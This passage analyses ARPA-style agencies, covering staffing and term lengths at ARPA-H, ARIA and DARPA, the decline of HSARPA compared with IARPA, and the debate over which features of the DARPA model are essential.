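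ARPA-H officials told GAO that they had trouble competing with private-sector salaries and benefits, although the 2026 flyer describes the pay as competitive with academia and the private sector. Only six of the 66 scientific staff had received a recruitment incentive, and four had received an advanced rate of pay. These figures probably understate how much the agency used its freedom to offer higher pay, since 46 of the 66 were on a flexible pay plan and could have received a higher salary from the start. ARPA-H had not checked whether the incentives worked, so it is not known how many good candidates it lost over pay.

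Special hiring powers also don't protect an agency from a government-wide order. After a White House order of July 7, 2025, ARPA-H announced a temporary hiring freeze and stopped reviewing applications for program manager jobs. The notice was still on its application page after the 2026 flyer invited people to apply, though it may have been out of date. A freeze hurts an ARPA more than an ordinary agency because an ARPA's managers serve limited terms. If a quarter of them leave each year and nobody replaces them, 100 managers become 75 after one year and about 56 after two.

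ARPA-E can also hire outside the civil service rules and offer more competitive salaries than most federal offices. But a candidate with a secure job has reason to hesitate, because the three-year term is short for someone who has to move a family to Washington and the White House has repeatedly proposed closing or shrinking the agency.

ARIA recruits its programme directors in groups. Its first eight joined in October 2023, according to *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, and another eight followed. ARIA set a deadline of September 28, 2026, for applications to a third cohort, which will start in May 2027. Members of a cohort can train together and compare mistakes, but if they all serve terms of the same length, they will also leave together. An agency with 16 directors in two equal cohorts could lose half of them within a few weeks, whereas one that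 hires continuously, as ARPA-H says it does, would lose one every few months. ARIA can reduce the problem by extending some contracts so that each new cohort overlaps with an earlier one.

### How a culture survives turnover

A quarter of DARPA's managers leave each year, but the agency still has about three experienced managers for every newcomer. Elliott said that managers put effort into mentoring new colleagues and that he could walk into anyone's office to talk about an idea. Justin Sanchez, who directed DARPA's biology office, called each employee a "steward of the culture" who later passes it on.

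Much of the teaching happens when managers pitch their programs. The main part of Elliott's interview was a practice pitch, so DARPA judged how well he could defend an ambitious idea before it hired him. After joining, a manager spends months revising a proposal, first for colleagues in the same office and then for the agency-wide Tech Council. At ARPA-E, new program directors pitch to existing directors and the leadership, and later justify their choice of teams to the leadership. Azoulay and colleagues think these meetings help preserve a culture of taking risks. Presumably newcomers learn what counts as a bold proposal by watching which ones are approved.

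Former managers help by recommending recruits and keeping up the agency's reputation. Office directors decide whom to hire, although at DARPA they rotate as well. Support staff may matter as much. Russell writes in Issues in Science and Technology that an ARPA can have up to five of them for each program manager, doing work such as contracting, hiring and running computer systems. Many of DARPA's support staff are contractors who help run the programs. Richardson and colleagues found that these contractors provided continuity and often knew a great deal about transition. A new manager who has never dealt with the Army can ask a contractor who worked for the last three managers. But DARPA warns that support teams also typically move on when programs end, so their knowledge can be lost too.

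Russell thinks a good origin story helps too. Everyone at DARPA knows about Sputnik, and everyone at IARPA knows what happened on September 11, 2001. He predicts that such stories sustain a shared sense of urgency that individual deadlines can't provide. ARPA-H has no single event like these, although most of its staff have probably seen a relative suffer from a disease that medicine couldn't cure.

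A new ARPA clone starts without its own experienced managers or alumni. Russell set up ARPA-H with a small team that had relatively little ARPA experience. The agency had no older managers to listen to a practice pitch, and it could not have many alumni until the first terms ended. A new agency can recruit DARPA alumni, as ARPA-H and ARIA did when they chose their current leaders. Elliott has also worked with Reinhardt on Brains, a training program for people who want to run ARPA-style research. But DARPA alumni learned the job with a military customer in the same department, and some of their habits may not suit a health agency.

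Replacing managers every few years also evidently doesn't prevent bad procedures from accumulating, because the rules outlast the managers. Elliott said that DARPA's staff add rules and procedures that pile up and start to contradict one another, and that decades might pass before somebody removes many of them. A short-term manager may even have less reason to fight a bad procedure, since most of the benefit would go to successors.

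### Evidence on the length of terms

No study seems to have compared ARPA managers who served terms of different lengths. In 2018 Azoulay and colleagues listed varying program directors' tenure among the "low-hanging fruit" for evaluation, but no agency appears to have tried it. The case for short terms is based mainly on what DARPA's own staff say about their workplace, while much of the case against them is based on complaints from companies whose programs were given new managers.

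An agency could test the effect of term length by randomly giving some new managers three-year contracts and others five-year contracts, then following all their programs for a decade, including those they handed over. This would be fairer than comparing ARPA-E with DARPA, which differ in far more than contract length. It would also be fairer than comparing ARPA-H managers who get a second term with those who don't, since the agency will presumably try to keep the better ones. With only a few dozen managers, the results would be imprecise, and an agency might struggle to explain to two equally good recruits why one got a longer contract.

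Until someone runs such a test, the arithmetic is the best guide. On that basis, a three-year term makes sense only if the agency often renews it or takes handovers seriously.

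## The decline of the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency

The Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA) declined even though it had limited terms for its scientists, a security mission and customers in its own department. Congress created it in November 2002, in the act that established the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) after the September 11 attacks. In 2018, the official in charge of the department's research told senators he would rather have a chief scientist's office.

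### The fund and who controlled it

According to the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, Congress set up an Acceleration Fund for HSARPA's director to administer and authorized $500 million for it in fiscal 2003. But an authorization only permits Congress to appropriate money later. Congress also reserved at least a tenth of the authorized amount, through fiscal 2005, for port and coastal security research agreed with the Coast Guard. The department could hire HSARPA's scientists under the same special authority as DARPA, for terms of up to five years before any extension. The director had to promote "revolutionary changes" in technology and also test and deploy equipment, a much broader job than DARPA's.

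HSARPA's director reported to the Under Secretary for Science and Technology, who ran a directorate with four main offices. In a 2003 interview published as AFCEA's *Homeland Security Research Develops*, HSARPA's deputy director, Jane Alexander, explained how the offices divided the work. Portfolio managers in the Office of Plans, Programs and Budgets asked the department's agencies what they needed. That office then ranked the projects, helped draw up the budget, and decided whether to use government laboratories or outsiders. HSARPA got the projects meant for companies and universities. It could expect more than half of a proposed $1 billion research budget, but the plans office would largely decide what the money was for.

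Alexander said that HSARPA, unlike DARPA, would pursue only requirements its users had already established, and she warned companies against sending unsolicited proposals. She left room for revolutionary projects and expected them to reach users more easily than DARPA's, because HSARPA could keep a project until a portfolio manager accepted it. This was a sensible answer to DARPA's transition problem, but an HSARPA program manager with an unusual idea had to persuade someone whose job was to meet the agencies' current needs.

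In January 2004 HSARPA's first director, David Bolka, said only about 10 percent of the agency's work was comparable to DARPA's. He called the name "a little bit of an unfortunate title for us" because it made everybody think of DARPA, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security research agency has lofty vision*. The directorate was then spending about 90 percent of its resources on immediate problems. Bolka expected more forward-looking research in four or five years, probably after he had left.

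The Congressional Research Service's *The DHS Directorate of Science and Technology* (2009) similarly reports that the directorate used HSARPA to fund essentially all of its outside research, most of which was conventional and only moderately risky. HSARPA was therefore mostly an ordinary research contracting office from the start, with a small part that followed the ARPA model.

### Three reorganizations

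The directorate was in political trouble by 2006. The Senate Appropriations Committee called it "a rudderless ship," and the House committee reported that many of the department's agencies were skeptical of its value or did not know what it could do for them.

Jay Cohen, who became under secretary that August, moved most outside research to six divisions organized by subject, such as explosives and border security. HSARPA kept only high-risk projects, in a new Office of Innovation. This made its work more like DARPA's but left the agency much smaller. Cohen aimed to spend 10 percent of the directorate's budget on high-risk research that would produce results in two to five years. He set aside 50 percent for products that could be delivered to the department's agencies within three years. A tenth of the directorate's fiscal 2009 budget was about $93 million, roughly 3 percent of what DARPA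 received.

Tara O'Toole, the under secretary from 2009 to 2013, tried to rebuild HSARPA. William Bonvillian, a specialist in innovation policy at MIT, thought the effort serious enough to treat HSARPA as, in practice, newer than IARPA or ARPA-E. An archived DHS page shows HSARPA's projects spread across six technical divisions. By 2016, according to DHS's *Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency*, it had four divisions and made "front-line products" for the border, transport security and other agencies. HSARPA was large again, but it was also back to doing much of the department's ordinary product development. Congress was still unhappy, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DHS S&T Directorate*, from around this time, says the appropriations committees had often complained about the direction of the research and how slowly technology reached users.

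In 2018 a bill in Congress would have abolished HSARPA and given its duties to a chief scientist. William Bryan, who had run the directorate as acting under secretary since May 2017, endorsed the change at his nomination hearing. According to MeriTalk, he said that a traditional ARPA often takes too long to reach a solution. He thought 60 to 70 percent of the solutions the department needed probably existed already, and he wanted his staff to look for them.

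That October Bryan divided the directorate into four offices, and HSARPA was not one of them. An Office of Mission and Capability Support took over most program management, according to MeriTalk's *DHS S&T Revamps Organizational Model*. Nextgov's *DHS Restructures Research Office to Meet Emerging Threats Head On* (2018) reported that the change was partly meant to give the department's agencies more say in the research done for them.

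Congress never repealed HSARPA's section of the law, and in 2015 it added a duty to develop technology for investigating child exploitation. HSARPA therefore still exists legally, though the department stopped organizing its research around it. The department's research continues under the directorate, for which the administration requested $754 million for fiscal 2027, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*.

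### Explanations of the decline

Bonvillian, in *IARPA*, blames HSARPA's place in the department. He writes that the department never let it operate as a separate unit, that a traditional budget and policy office absorbed it, and that many early staff from DARPA left in frustration. His account is only a few sentences long, and he declines to evaluate HSARPA further. Alexander's description differs slightly in that HSARPA was formally its own office, but it supports Bonvillian's main point because the planning and budget office set the priorities.

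HSARPA had plenty of money when its early problems arose, but little control over its purpose. The directorate ended fiscal 2003 with $353 million uncommitted to any project, and fiscal 2006 with $404 million. In those years Congress consistently gave the directorate more than it had requested, and the directorate was slow to hire program managers who could spend the money. Congress eventually took back $145 million. These figures cover the whole directorate, but HSARPA handled nearly all the outside research, so its programs probably accounted for a good part of the delay. After 2006 HSARPA had more freedom to take risks, but much less money.

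Poor staffing was probably a result of HSARPA's weak position as well as a cause of its decline. The agency had DARPA's hiring authority and planned to start with 20 to 35 technical program managers. Alexander, one of its leaders, knew the model well after three years as DARPA's deputy director. If Bonvillian is right about the departures, experienced people came and found they could not work as they had at DARPA. But slow hiring also hurt the agency, because the unspent money gave Congress a reason to doubt the directorate.

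Some under secretaries supported HSARPA. Cohen wanted it to take more risks, and O'Toole wanted to restore it. But each under secretary could redefine the agency, and its role changed in 2006, after 2009 and again in 2018. A manager starting a five-year program could not count on the same organization being there at the end. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2009 that high-risk research would probably need a sustained and significant financial commitment, which HSARPA never had.

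Short-term work was attractive because border officers and airport screeners have to check people and luggage every day with whatever equipment they have, and because many officials in 2003 expected another attack soon. Alexander gave the example of BioWatch, a system for detecting biological agents in the air of American cities. Staff had to drive to every collector each day, remove the filter and take it to a laboratory. An obvious improvement was a box that could analyze the air on the spot. A new way to monitor much wider areas might have been more valuable, but the people running BioWatch could more easily explain why they needed the box.

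Cohen's reorganization gave these customers more formal power. Teams that included officials from the department's agencies identified gaps in the agencies' equipment, and the directorate tried to deliver products to their acquisition programs within three years. In 2007 the Senate committee that had called the directorate rudderless praised its "rapid progress." The directorate had good political reasons to favor near-term products, even though Cohen also wanted HSARPA to be bolder.

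The directorate's customers were also fragmented. It originally tried to serve state and local emergency services, whose equipment and training varied widely, as well as the department's own agencies. Alexander said that affordability would have to drive HSARPA's designs, because equipment that nobody can afford is useless. Cohen reduced the fragmentation by treating the department's agencies as the immediate customers. HSARPA still did not recover its earlier role, so fragmentation was probably not the main problem, though two years was a short time in which to judge.

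Others thought the department should never have copied DARPA. In *Deploying Homeland Security Technology*, Link and Henrich (2003) argued that DARPA's method works only if the agency can specify what it needs, what that should look like and when it will need it, and that none of this was possible in homeland security. This describes DARPA poorly, but the objection applies better to HSARPA, which planned to wait for users to state their requirements.

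Bryan's case against an ARPA is stronger. If another agency already has a suitable device, buying more of them is cheaper and faster than research. At his hearing, a senator pointed out that the customs and border agency had nonlethal devices for stopping boats and the Coast Guard did not. But Bryan offered his figure, that 60 to 70 percent of the department's problems already had solutions, as a belief, and even if it was right, an ARPA is supposed to work on the other 30 to 40 percent.

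Of these explanations, short-term demand combined with weak control of the budget fits the record best. Any ARPA's customers will want some things quickly, but at HSARPA the officials responsible for meeting those requests also decided how to spend most of the money.

### The comparison with IARPA

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which began operating in 2007, also has a security mission and government customers. Its first director, Lisa Porter, had been a DARPA program manager and tried to reproduce DARPA's strengths.

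| | HSARPA | IARPA |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Under Secretary for Science and Technology | Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| Budget | Hundreds of millions of dollars at first, for priorities set largely by another office; about $93 million a year under Cohen's target | Classified |
| Choice of programs | Portfolio managers and user requirements | Program managers' pitches, approved by the director and deputy director |
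| Customers | Border, transport and other DHS agencies; at first also state and local emergency services | Intelligence agencies |
| Early leadership | A Navy and telecommunications veteran, with a former DARPA deputy director as second in command | A former DARPA program manager |
| Status in 2026 | In the statute, but no longer a main office | Active |

IARPA brings its customers in early without letting them choose its programs. The intelligence agencies that might use a technology take part in the pitch, the review of proposals and a progress review every six months. IARPA often pays several teams to compete on the same problem. It spends about a quarter of its budget on independent testing, so an agency considering the winning technology can see how well it worked.

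According to Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA when Bonvillian wrote, 70 percent of IARPA programs past their midpoint had transferred at least one technology to an intelligence agency. One technology is a low standard for a whole program, and outsiders have trouble checking the figure. Still, IARPA seems to have had a much better relationship with its customers than HSARPA's directorate had in 2006.

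The comparison makes some explanations of HSARPA's decline less convincing, because IARPA has survived similar problems. Like HSARPA, IARPA serves many customers, since the US intelligence community has 18 members, which Bonvillian describes as conservative about new technology. It also hires slowly, because its program managers need a high-level security clearance, which can take more than a year.

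IARPA also had a narrower job than HSARPA. Alexander pointed out that HSARPA was the outside funding arm for all of its department's technology needs, while DARPA is only one part of the Pentagon's research system. IARPA is also only one part of intelligence research, because the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency have their own research organizations. An official who wants a better tool next year can often ask those organizations instead.

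HSARPA's history shows that a security mission and customers in the same department are not enough to sustain an ARPA. It does not show which missing feature mattered most, because IARPA, which survived, differed from HSARPA in its leadership, the scope of its job and its control over programs. IARPA also took over work from an existing research office, and its classified budget is harder to attack in public. Survival also does not prove that an agency is worth its cost. ARPA-E provides a little more evidence, since it has survived with its own budget line and a director who reports directly to the Secretary, but without a customer in its department. This suggests that independence from the parent department may matter more than having a customer there.

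IARPA is moving closer to the immediate needs of its customers, the intelligence agencies. In April 2026 it opened five programs on artificial intelligence, for uses such as analyzing satellite images and videos. IARPA (2026) described the programs as a way to speed up delivery to the agencies, and its director, Russell Miller, said he wanted IARPA to be their "front door" for emerging technology requirements. Executive Gov's *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* reports that the programs use prototype agreements under other transaction authority. In July IARPA launched an online marketplace that connects companies with the agencies' requirements (Edwards, 2026, *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement*).

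As acting director of IARPA's parent office, Bill Pulte removed about 50 people in less than a week in June, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*. The Senate confirmed a permanent director, Jay Clayton, the following month. IARPA still has support in Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would repeal several other offices, including the intelligence community's innovation unit, but give IARPA two new research tasks. IARPA would study how the intelligence agencies' use of AI could contribute to accidental escalation, and what might happen when their AI systems interact with an adversary's.

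IARPA can deliver faster without becoming another HSARPA, as long as its managers can still start programs that no agency has requested. But they have somewhat less room to do so when Congress assigns research topics and when leaders want to be the first point of contact for agencies' requirements.

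## Which features are essential, and the charge of cargo-cult imitation

HSARPA had DARPA's hiring authority and a similar name, but it worked mainly as an ordinary contracting office. Adam Russell worried about a similar result in 2022, while setting up ARPA-H. He writes in Issues in Science and Technology that he did not know enough to be sure of avoiding a "cargo cult" with "all the ARPA window dressing and none of the substance."

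The term "cargo cult" comes from a popular story, which anthropologists distrust, about Pacific islanders who built imitation airstrips after the Second World War, hoping cargo planes would return. In 1974 the physicist Richard Feynman applied the term to research that looks scientific but lacks what makes science work.

### The charge and who makes it

A legislature can copy only the features it can write into law, such as fixed terms, special hiring powers and a director who reports to top officials. DARPA's results may also have depended on managers with unusual judgment, contractors who could carry out their ideas, and senior officials who wanted the resulting technology. Even DARPA's staff may not know which of these mattered. A new agency could copy the visible features, teach everyone the Heilmeier questions, and look convincing for ten years, because nobody expects a breakthrough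 sooner.

Versions of this charge predate ARPA-E. The defense analyst Richard Van Atta told a House subcommittee in *Energy Research and the "DARPA Model"* (2007) that the idea should not be "to make something look like DARPA." He wanted Congress to find problems as pressing as those that had driven DARPA and let an agency grow around them. Two years later, Erica Fuchs wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that it was unclear how much the "DARPA wannabes" had taken from DARPA "besides its initials." She was judging ARPA-E very early, when it had one program manager and no director. Benjamin Reinhardt, in the excerpt on Marginal Revolution, warns that people who talk about the ARPA model may be "attributing more structure to the process than actually exists."

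Other critics think the missing substance was always outside the agency, in the contractors and companies that carried out its projects. Eric Gilliam, who studies the history of research organizations, argues in a piece for the Good Science Project that many of ARPA's best projects came from exceptional contractors with a rare combination of traits. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) credits the industrial laboratories and engineering firms that could turn DARPA's ideas into working systems, and argues that the United States no longer has them. If that is right, DARPA has lost the laboratories and firms it relied on, and its American clones never had them.

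William Bonvillian disagrees with the critics, writing in *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones* that the two clones show the model to be "now a proven one." He knows ARPA-E well, having testified for the law that created it and advised the Department of Energy on its organization. But most of his evidence concerns how the two agencies work and how promising their projects look, not results on DARPA's scale.

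### Five lists of essential features

The charge of cargo-cult imitation is useful to someone founding an agency only if it distinguishes the ARPA model's essential features from its superficial ones. The table compares five attempts to identify the essential features.

| Feature | Who stresses it | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Program managers with real authority | All five | None on the principle |
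| Building communities of researchers | All five | Central for Fuchs and Bonvillian; one part of program design for Azoulay and colleagues |
| Independence from the parent department | Van Atta, Bonvillian, Reinhardt, Azoulay and colleagues | Fuchs thinks managers' methods lasted longer than any organizational structure |
| A powerful backer above the agency | Van Atta, Bonvillian | Azoulay and colleagues stress direct access to the top more than active backing |
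| A clear mission | Van Atta, Bonvillian, Azoulay and colleagues | Bonvillian also wants close links to users; Fuchs thinks a military customer is unnecessary |
| Short terms | Bonvillian, Fuchs, Reinhardt, Azoulay and colleagues | Absent from Van Atta's 2007 list |
| Changing or ending weak projects | Bonvillian, Reinhardt, Azoulay and colleagues | Van Atta puts outcomes ahead of strict metrics |

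The agreement about program managers is weaker evidence than it looks, because these writers are not independent of one another. Fuchs cites Van Atta's testimony and is one of Azoulay's three co-authors. Bonvillian and Van Atta have written about DARPA together. An error in the early accounts could easily have spread to the later ones.

The sharpest disagreement is about senior backing. Bonvillian describes a good research organization as an island with a bridge. Its researchers are kept away from bureaucrats but connected to someone powerful enough to get their work adopted. Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, which pioneered much of personal computing, was an island without a bridge. Van Atta also thinks the role of the Secretary of Defense and the Pentagon's research chief "cannot be overstated." He pointed out that DARPA had built up a new computing industry while IBM dominated the old one,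 and doubted that a civilian agency could stand up to incumbents as effectively. Azoulay and colleagues, by contrast, place most of the important powers with the program manager. An agency founded on their list could have excellent managers but no senior official to get their work adopted.

Milestones are also disputed. In the late 1970s DARPA began Assault Breaker, intended as a complete system for hitting distant targets precisely. It never became one, but it led to the JSTARS radar aircraft and the ATACMS missile, which the military used. Van Atta gives this as an example of why DARPA looks at outcomes. A manager who strictly enforced the original goal might have ended the program and lost both.

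### What changed at DARPA and what stayed the same

Van Atta asked his audience, "Which DARPA?" In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, he and Cheney later studied how nine programs started and found no standard process. Several interviewees considered their own program atypical, so they concluded that atypical programs are common. They did not pick the nine at random, and most dated from periods of unusual political or top-down influence, which may exaggerate the variety.

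The stealth aircraft program is hard to reconcile with the belief that good programs come from program managers. In 1974, Chuck Myers, an official in the Pentagon's research office, suggested a hard-to-detect combat aircraft to Robert Moore, the deputy head of a DARPA office. Moore put the idea forward and told a newly recruited program manager, Ken Perko, to ask aircraft companies for designs. Perko did not ask Lockheed, because it did not seem active in that kind of aircraft. Lockheed heard about the work, got permission to take part without pay, and eventually built the plane.

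The computing office behind the ARPANET was also less bottom-up than the ARPA model is supposed to be. In *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, Gilliam (2025) writes that the office's early directors usually supplied the vision, and many program managers carried out someone else's. One advantage was that the office could pursue unlikely approaches that a manager free to choose might have skipped. In the early 1980s its director, Robert Kahn, thought that artificial intelligence needed computers about a thousand times more powerful, saw three possible routes to them, and funded all three.

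Other programs did start with a manager. Benjamin Mann, a mathematician at the National Science Foundation, came to DARPA in 2004 with a well-developed plan for using topology, the mathematics of shape, to find patterns in huge data sets. The program led to a software company with more than 100 employees. Mann started the program under Tony Tether, the director best known for controlling programs from above, so practice evidently differed between offices as well as between decades.

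DARPA's aims changed as often as its methods. In the 1960s the computing office paid for the best research it could find and assumed that whatever was good for the country would be good for the military. After the Mansfield provision, managers had to describe the same kind of work in terms of its military uses. In the mid-1970s Heilmeier mocked the agency as "NSF West" and demanded practical applications. His successor, Robert Fossum, partly reversed this. Kahn had agreed to run the computing office only if it got more money for basic research, and by 1982 its budget had recovered to $82 million.

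From the late 1980s until about 1996, DARPA spent heavily on helping American industry compete. Tether ended the looser management of the 1990s and turned the agency back toward military needs. The share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half. For many programs he required a "budget wedge," a promise from one of the armed services to keep funding the work if it met its targets.

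Important results came from both the loose and the strict periods. Bolt, Beranek and Newman had the first ARPANET equipment running nine months after winning the contract, with very little paperwork. Heilmeier approved the stealth demonstrator only after insisting on Air Force support. Under Tether, DARPA held its desert races for driverless cars and began a program on artificial arms. Geoffrey Ling, an Army doctor who had treated soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan, led the arm program, which lasted at least ten years and cost more than $100 million. The Food and Drug Administration approved one of the arms it produced.

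Strict milestones therefore seem neither necessary for a breakthrough nor incompatible with one, but contractors can game them. In the 1980s Martin Marietta, the main contractor on DARPA's driverless land vehicle, pressed the agency to define intermediate benchmarks and then met them with as little new technology as possible. DARPA dropped the company after the first phase, and Carnegie Mellon University became the center of the work.

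The features that stayed the same are harder to judge. DARPA has always paid outsiders to do the research, hired expert managers for limited terms and kept some distance from the armed services. Because these features hardly varied, DARPA's history cannot show what would have happened without them. They may be essential, or DARPA may have succeeded for other reasons and kept them out of habit.

Gilliam names two constants, a clear relationship with a customer and empowered visionaries instead of funding panels. The first does not fit his own examples well. Early computing managers gave little thought to particular military uses, and DARPA built the driverless vehicle although the Army had shown little interest in it. DARPA was always close to the military but did not always treat it as a customer. The second constant fits better, as long as an office director can count as the visionary.

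### Results before and after 1972

Reinhardt sorted by date the successes that DARPA itself advertises. *A Case Study on DARPA* (Yerger, 2024) reports that more than 70 percent of the "outlier" successes, those that created or upended whole markets, came from before 1972, when the agency was 14 years old. If 70 percent came in the first 14 years and 30 percent in the next 48, the early agency produced them about eight times as fast.

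Yerger, an economist, connects this with the freedom that ARPA lost when Congress increased its oversight, but warns that the correlation does not prove causation. Other things changed too. The Cold War was at its height in ARPA's early years, and computer science was a new field full of unsolved problems. Reinhardt estimates that experienced engineers in industry earned only about 20 percent more than ARPA's managers in the 1960s, while large technology companies now pay at least twice what ARPA does. Inventions from the 1960s have also had much longer to become famous.

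Moving the dividing line from 1972 to 1984 could also change which reform seems to have done the damage. Gilliam reports that people who worked with DARPA before and after the 1984 competition law often consider that law the real end of the old agency. One program manager, Paul Losleben, said he had twice the budget afterward and accomplished less. Kahn and Vinton Cerf started designing the internet's protocols in 1973, and the stealth aircraft flew in 1977, so both belong to the earlier period only if the line is 1984.

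### Famous successes and forgotten failures

Skeptics think DARPA's reputation depends a lot on which programs people remember. Cheney and Van Atta acknowledge this problem in their own study, because DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures and managers talk more freely about programs that are already public.

A list of successes can mislead readers about how often DARPA's programs succeed. If 100 managers each start a program every four years, DARPA has begun about 1,500 programs in sixty years. A success rate of only 1 percent would give it 15 famous inventions, enough for an impressive list. Reinhardt estimates that 5 to 10 percent of programs are transformative, which would mean between 75 and 150. DARPA may have that many, since a program can transform a narrow military field without becoming famous, but the usual list of the internet, stealth and GPS receivers does not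 establish it.

The historian Alex Roland, one of the few academics to get into DARPA's archives, makes a more basic objection. In a response to Fuchs that Bonvillian quotes, he says accounts like hers depend on "two unprovable assumptions": that DARPA has succeeded, and that the reasons are knowable and replicable. Roland grants that considerable evidence and a wide consensus support both. He has also suggested that 85 percent of DARPA's projects miss their planned goals.

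Some ARPA programs failed despite having features on the lists. Strategic Computing, which spent more than $1 billion over a decade from 1983, came largely from the computing office that had built the ARPANET. It had expert managers and ambitious goals but missed most of its initial targets. Project AGILE, ARPA's research for the war in Vietnam, had considerable independence and hardly any outside scrutiny. Yerger calls it "an unmitigated disaster." It went on for more than a decade, and a court convicted the official in charge, William Godel, of embezzlement.

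Independence and strong managers may still be useful despite these cases. An agency that takes large risks will have large failures, and some of Strategic Computing's money supported Carnegie Mellon's work on driverless vehicles. But a feature present in both the ARPANET and AGILE cannot alone explain why their outcomes differed. The skeptics' argument weakens the lists of essential features more than it weakens DARPA's overall record, because one can be fairly confident that DARPA helped create several major technologies without knowing why it succeeded.

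### Practices that only work together

Azoulay and colleagues suspect a more hopeful explanation for the lack of clear answers, that the elements of the model depend on each other. Economists call two practices complementary if adopting one raises the return to adopting the other.

Imagine a fund with $30 million. A project costs $1 million in its first year and $2 million after that. A review panel picks safe projects, each of which produces $4 million in benefits. A program manager picks risky ones, each with a 10 percent chance of producing $30 million and otherwise producing nothing. The fund can also spend $6 million on close supervision to identify, after a year, the projects that will fail and stop them. The expected benefits are as follows.

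| | All projects run to the end | Failing projects stop after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Panel chooses | $40 million | $32 million |
| Manager chooses | $30 million | $60 million |

Letting a manager choose projects reduces the fund's return if adopted alone, and so does supervision. With a panel and no supervision, the fund pays for ten safe projects and gets $40 million. If a manager chooses instead, ten risky projects yield one success on average, worth $30 million. If the fund keeps the panel and adds supervision, it can afford only eight projects and has none to stop, so it gets $32 million.

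With both practices, the remaining $24 million lets the fund start 20 risky projects, which cost $20 million in the first year. On average two look promising. Finishing them costs another $4 million, and they produce $60 million. Supervision thus adds $30 million when a manager chooses the projects and loses $8 million when a panel does.

Partial copying is risky because a cautious government might try one practice at a time, see results get worse, and go back to expert panels without finding the best combination. It is also likely to start with whatever is politically easiest. Milestones are easier to defend than letting one official overrule the experts, so an agency could adopt only the milestones and end up paying for close supervision of projects too safe to need it.

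The example's result also depends heavily on the fund ending 90 percent of its projects. Reinhardt reports that DARPA ends about 10 percent early, and ARPA-E's rate is similar or lower. If the manager in the example stopped only a tenth of the projects, the fund could start between eight and nine, and the expected benefit would drop to about $26 million, the worst of all the cases. If the elements are complementary at ARPA-E, the gain probably comes more from redirecting projects, which its program directors do constantly, than from ending them.

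Complementarity is hard to disprove. Whenever a clone disappoints, a supporter of the model can point to a practice it lacked, as HSARPA lacked control over its own priorities. The seven features in the earlier table allow 128 combinations, and only a handful of ARPAs exist. To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to say in advance which practices an agency needs, then accept the failure of an agency that had them all as evidence against it. A large agency could also test the example by randomly assigning new programs to the four combinations of panel or manager and light or close supervision.

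### Three conditions for a suitable field

Even a complete copy of DARPA could fail in the wrong field. Azoulay and colleagues propose three conditions for what they call an "ARPA-ble" problem.

The first essential feature is a mission with measurable goals, like ARPA-E's target price for grid storage. This requirement rules out research with no practical purpose in view, such as high-energy physics.

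The technology should also be at an early stage. Azoulay and colleagues explain this with the S-curve, a graph of a technology's performance against the research effort put into it. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology approaches its limits. The ARPA model suits the beginning of the curve, when a technology exists but few people have explored it. It is a poor fit for projects that would improve a mature technology, such as an engine, by a few percent. Homeland security was also a poor fit by this standard if most of the solutions the department needed already existed, as its acting research chief believed.

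The last condition is an obstacle on the path to market, as in energy. If private companies readily develop a promising idea, a government has little reason to pay for it. In defense, secrecy rules are part of the obstacle because they can prevent a company from selling a military product to anyone else.

Some evidence suggests that ARPA-E funds work between basic and applied research. Azoulay and colleagues cite a study by Anna Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti, which found that ARPA-E awards led to patents more often than similar awards from other parts of the Department of Energy, and to publications at least as often. This shows where ARPA-E operates, but it doesn't show that the model would fail for research that is more basic or more applied.

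The first two conditions are also in tension, because a sensible numerical target is hardest to set for a technology that barely exists. J. C. R. Licklider wanted computers that would work interactively with people and share information over networks. According to Yerger, this vision had no specific goals or roadmap. A strict reading of the first condition would have excluded the work that led to the ARPANET, the strongest example in the model's favor. It seems more reasonable to require a mission that lets a manager recognize progress, even if the numbers have to come later.

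### Russell's six predictions

Russell responded to the cargo-cult problem by treating every opinion about ARPAs as a testable prediction. The advice he found was often contradictory, such as that an ARPA should be agile but build continuity, or that it should drop many early ideas but avoid ending the good ones too soon. He added six predictions of his own and said he expected at least a few to be wrong.

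| Prediction | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| "Endurgency": a compelling origin story keeps an agency urgent and helps it succeed | Survey whether staff agree on their "Sputnik moment," and whether agreement predicts impact |
| "Catechommitted": an agency does better if it sticks to clear rules for approving and ending programs | See whether successes and failures came from the same process, and whether that predicts major achievements |
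| "Empathineering": managing incentives, egos and conflicts matters even in a technology agency | Ask all staff whether they feel safe to fail, and whether their answers predict impact |
| "Solvationism": looking for problems with ready solutions reduces impact | Estimate each project's risk in advance and track how many fail |
| "Badvocacy": heavy-handed supporters reduce an agency's long-term impact | Measure its freedom to make unpopular decisions; see whether supporters defend its failures |
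| "Alienabling": recruiting people who cross between fields improves impact | Use data on careers and research networks to find such people and see whether agencies recruit and support them |

The second prediction comes closest to describing a cargo cult. Russell has heard many people call the Heilmeier questions merely suggestive, and has seen managers decide by instinct and then answer the questions to justify the decision. An agency that worked this way would have the right paperwork, and an outsider could not tell it from one that used the questions seriously. The people whose programs it rejected might be able to tell, which is one reason Russell thinks they should understand the principles behind a refusal.

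Russell's last prediction challenges the way most agencies recruit. He distinguishes "aliens," who enter a new field out of curiosity and learn how it works, from experts, who know one subject deeply and may overrate what they know about others. Experts are easier to find, and hiring them is easier to defend, because they have publications and prizes. The prediction may be right even though it favors people like Russell, an anthropologist who became a DARPA program manager.

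Several of the proposed tests compare staff attitudes with an agency's impact. Even with enough ARPAs to compare, the impact could be causing the attitudes, since people who work at a successful agency will probably feel safer about failing and tell better stories about its origin.

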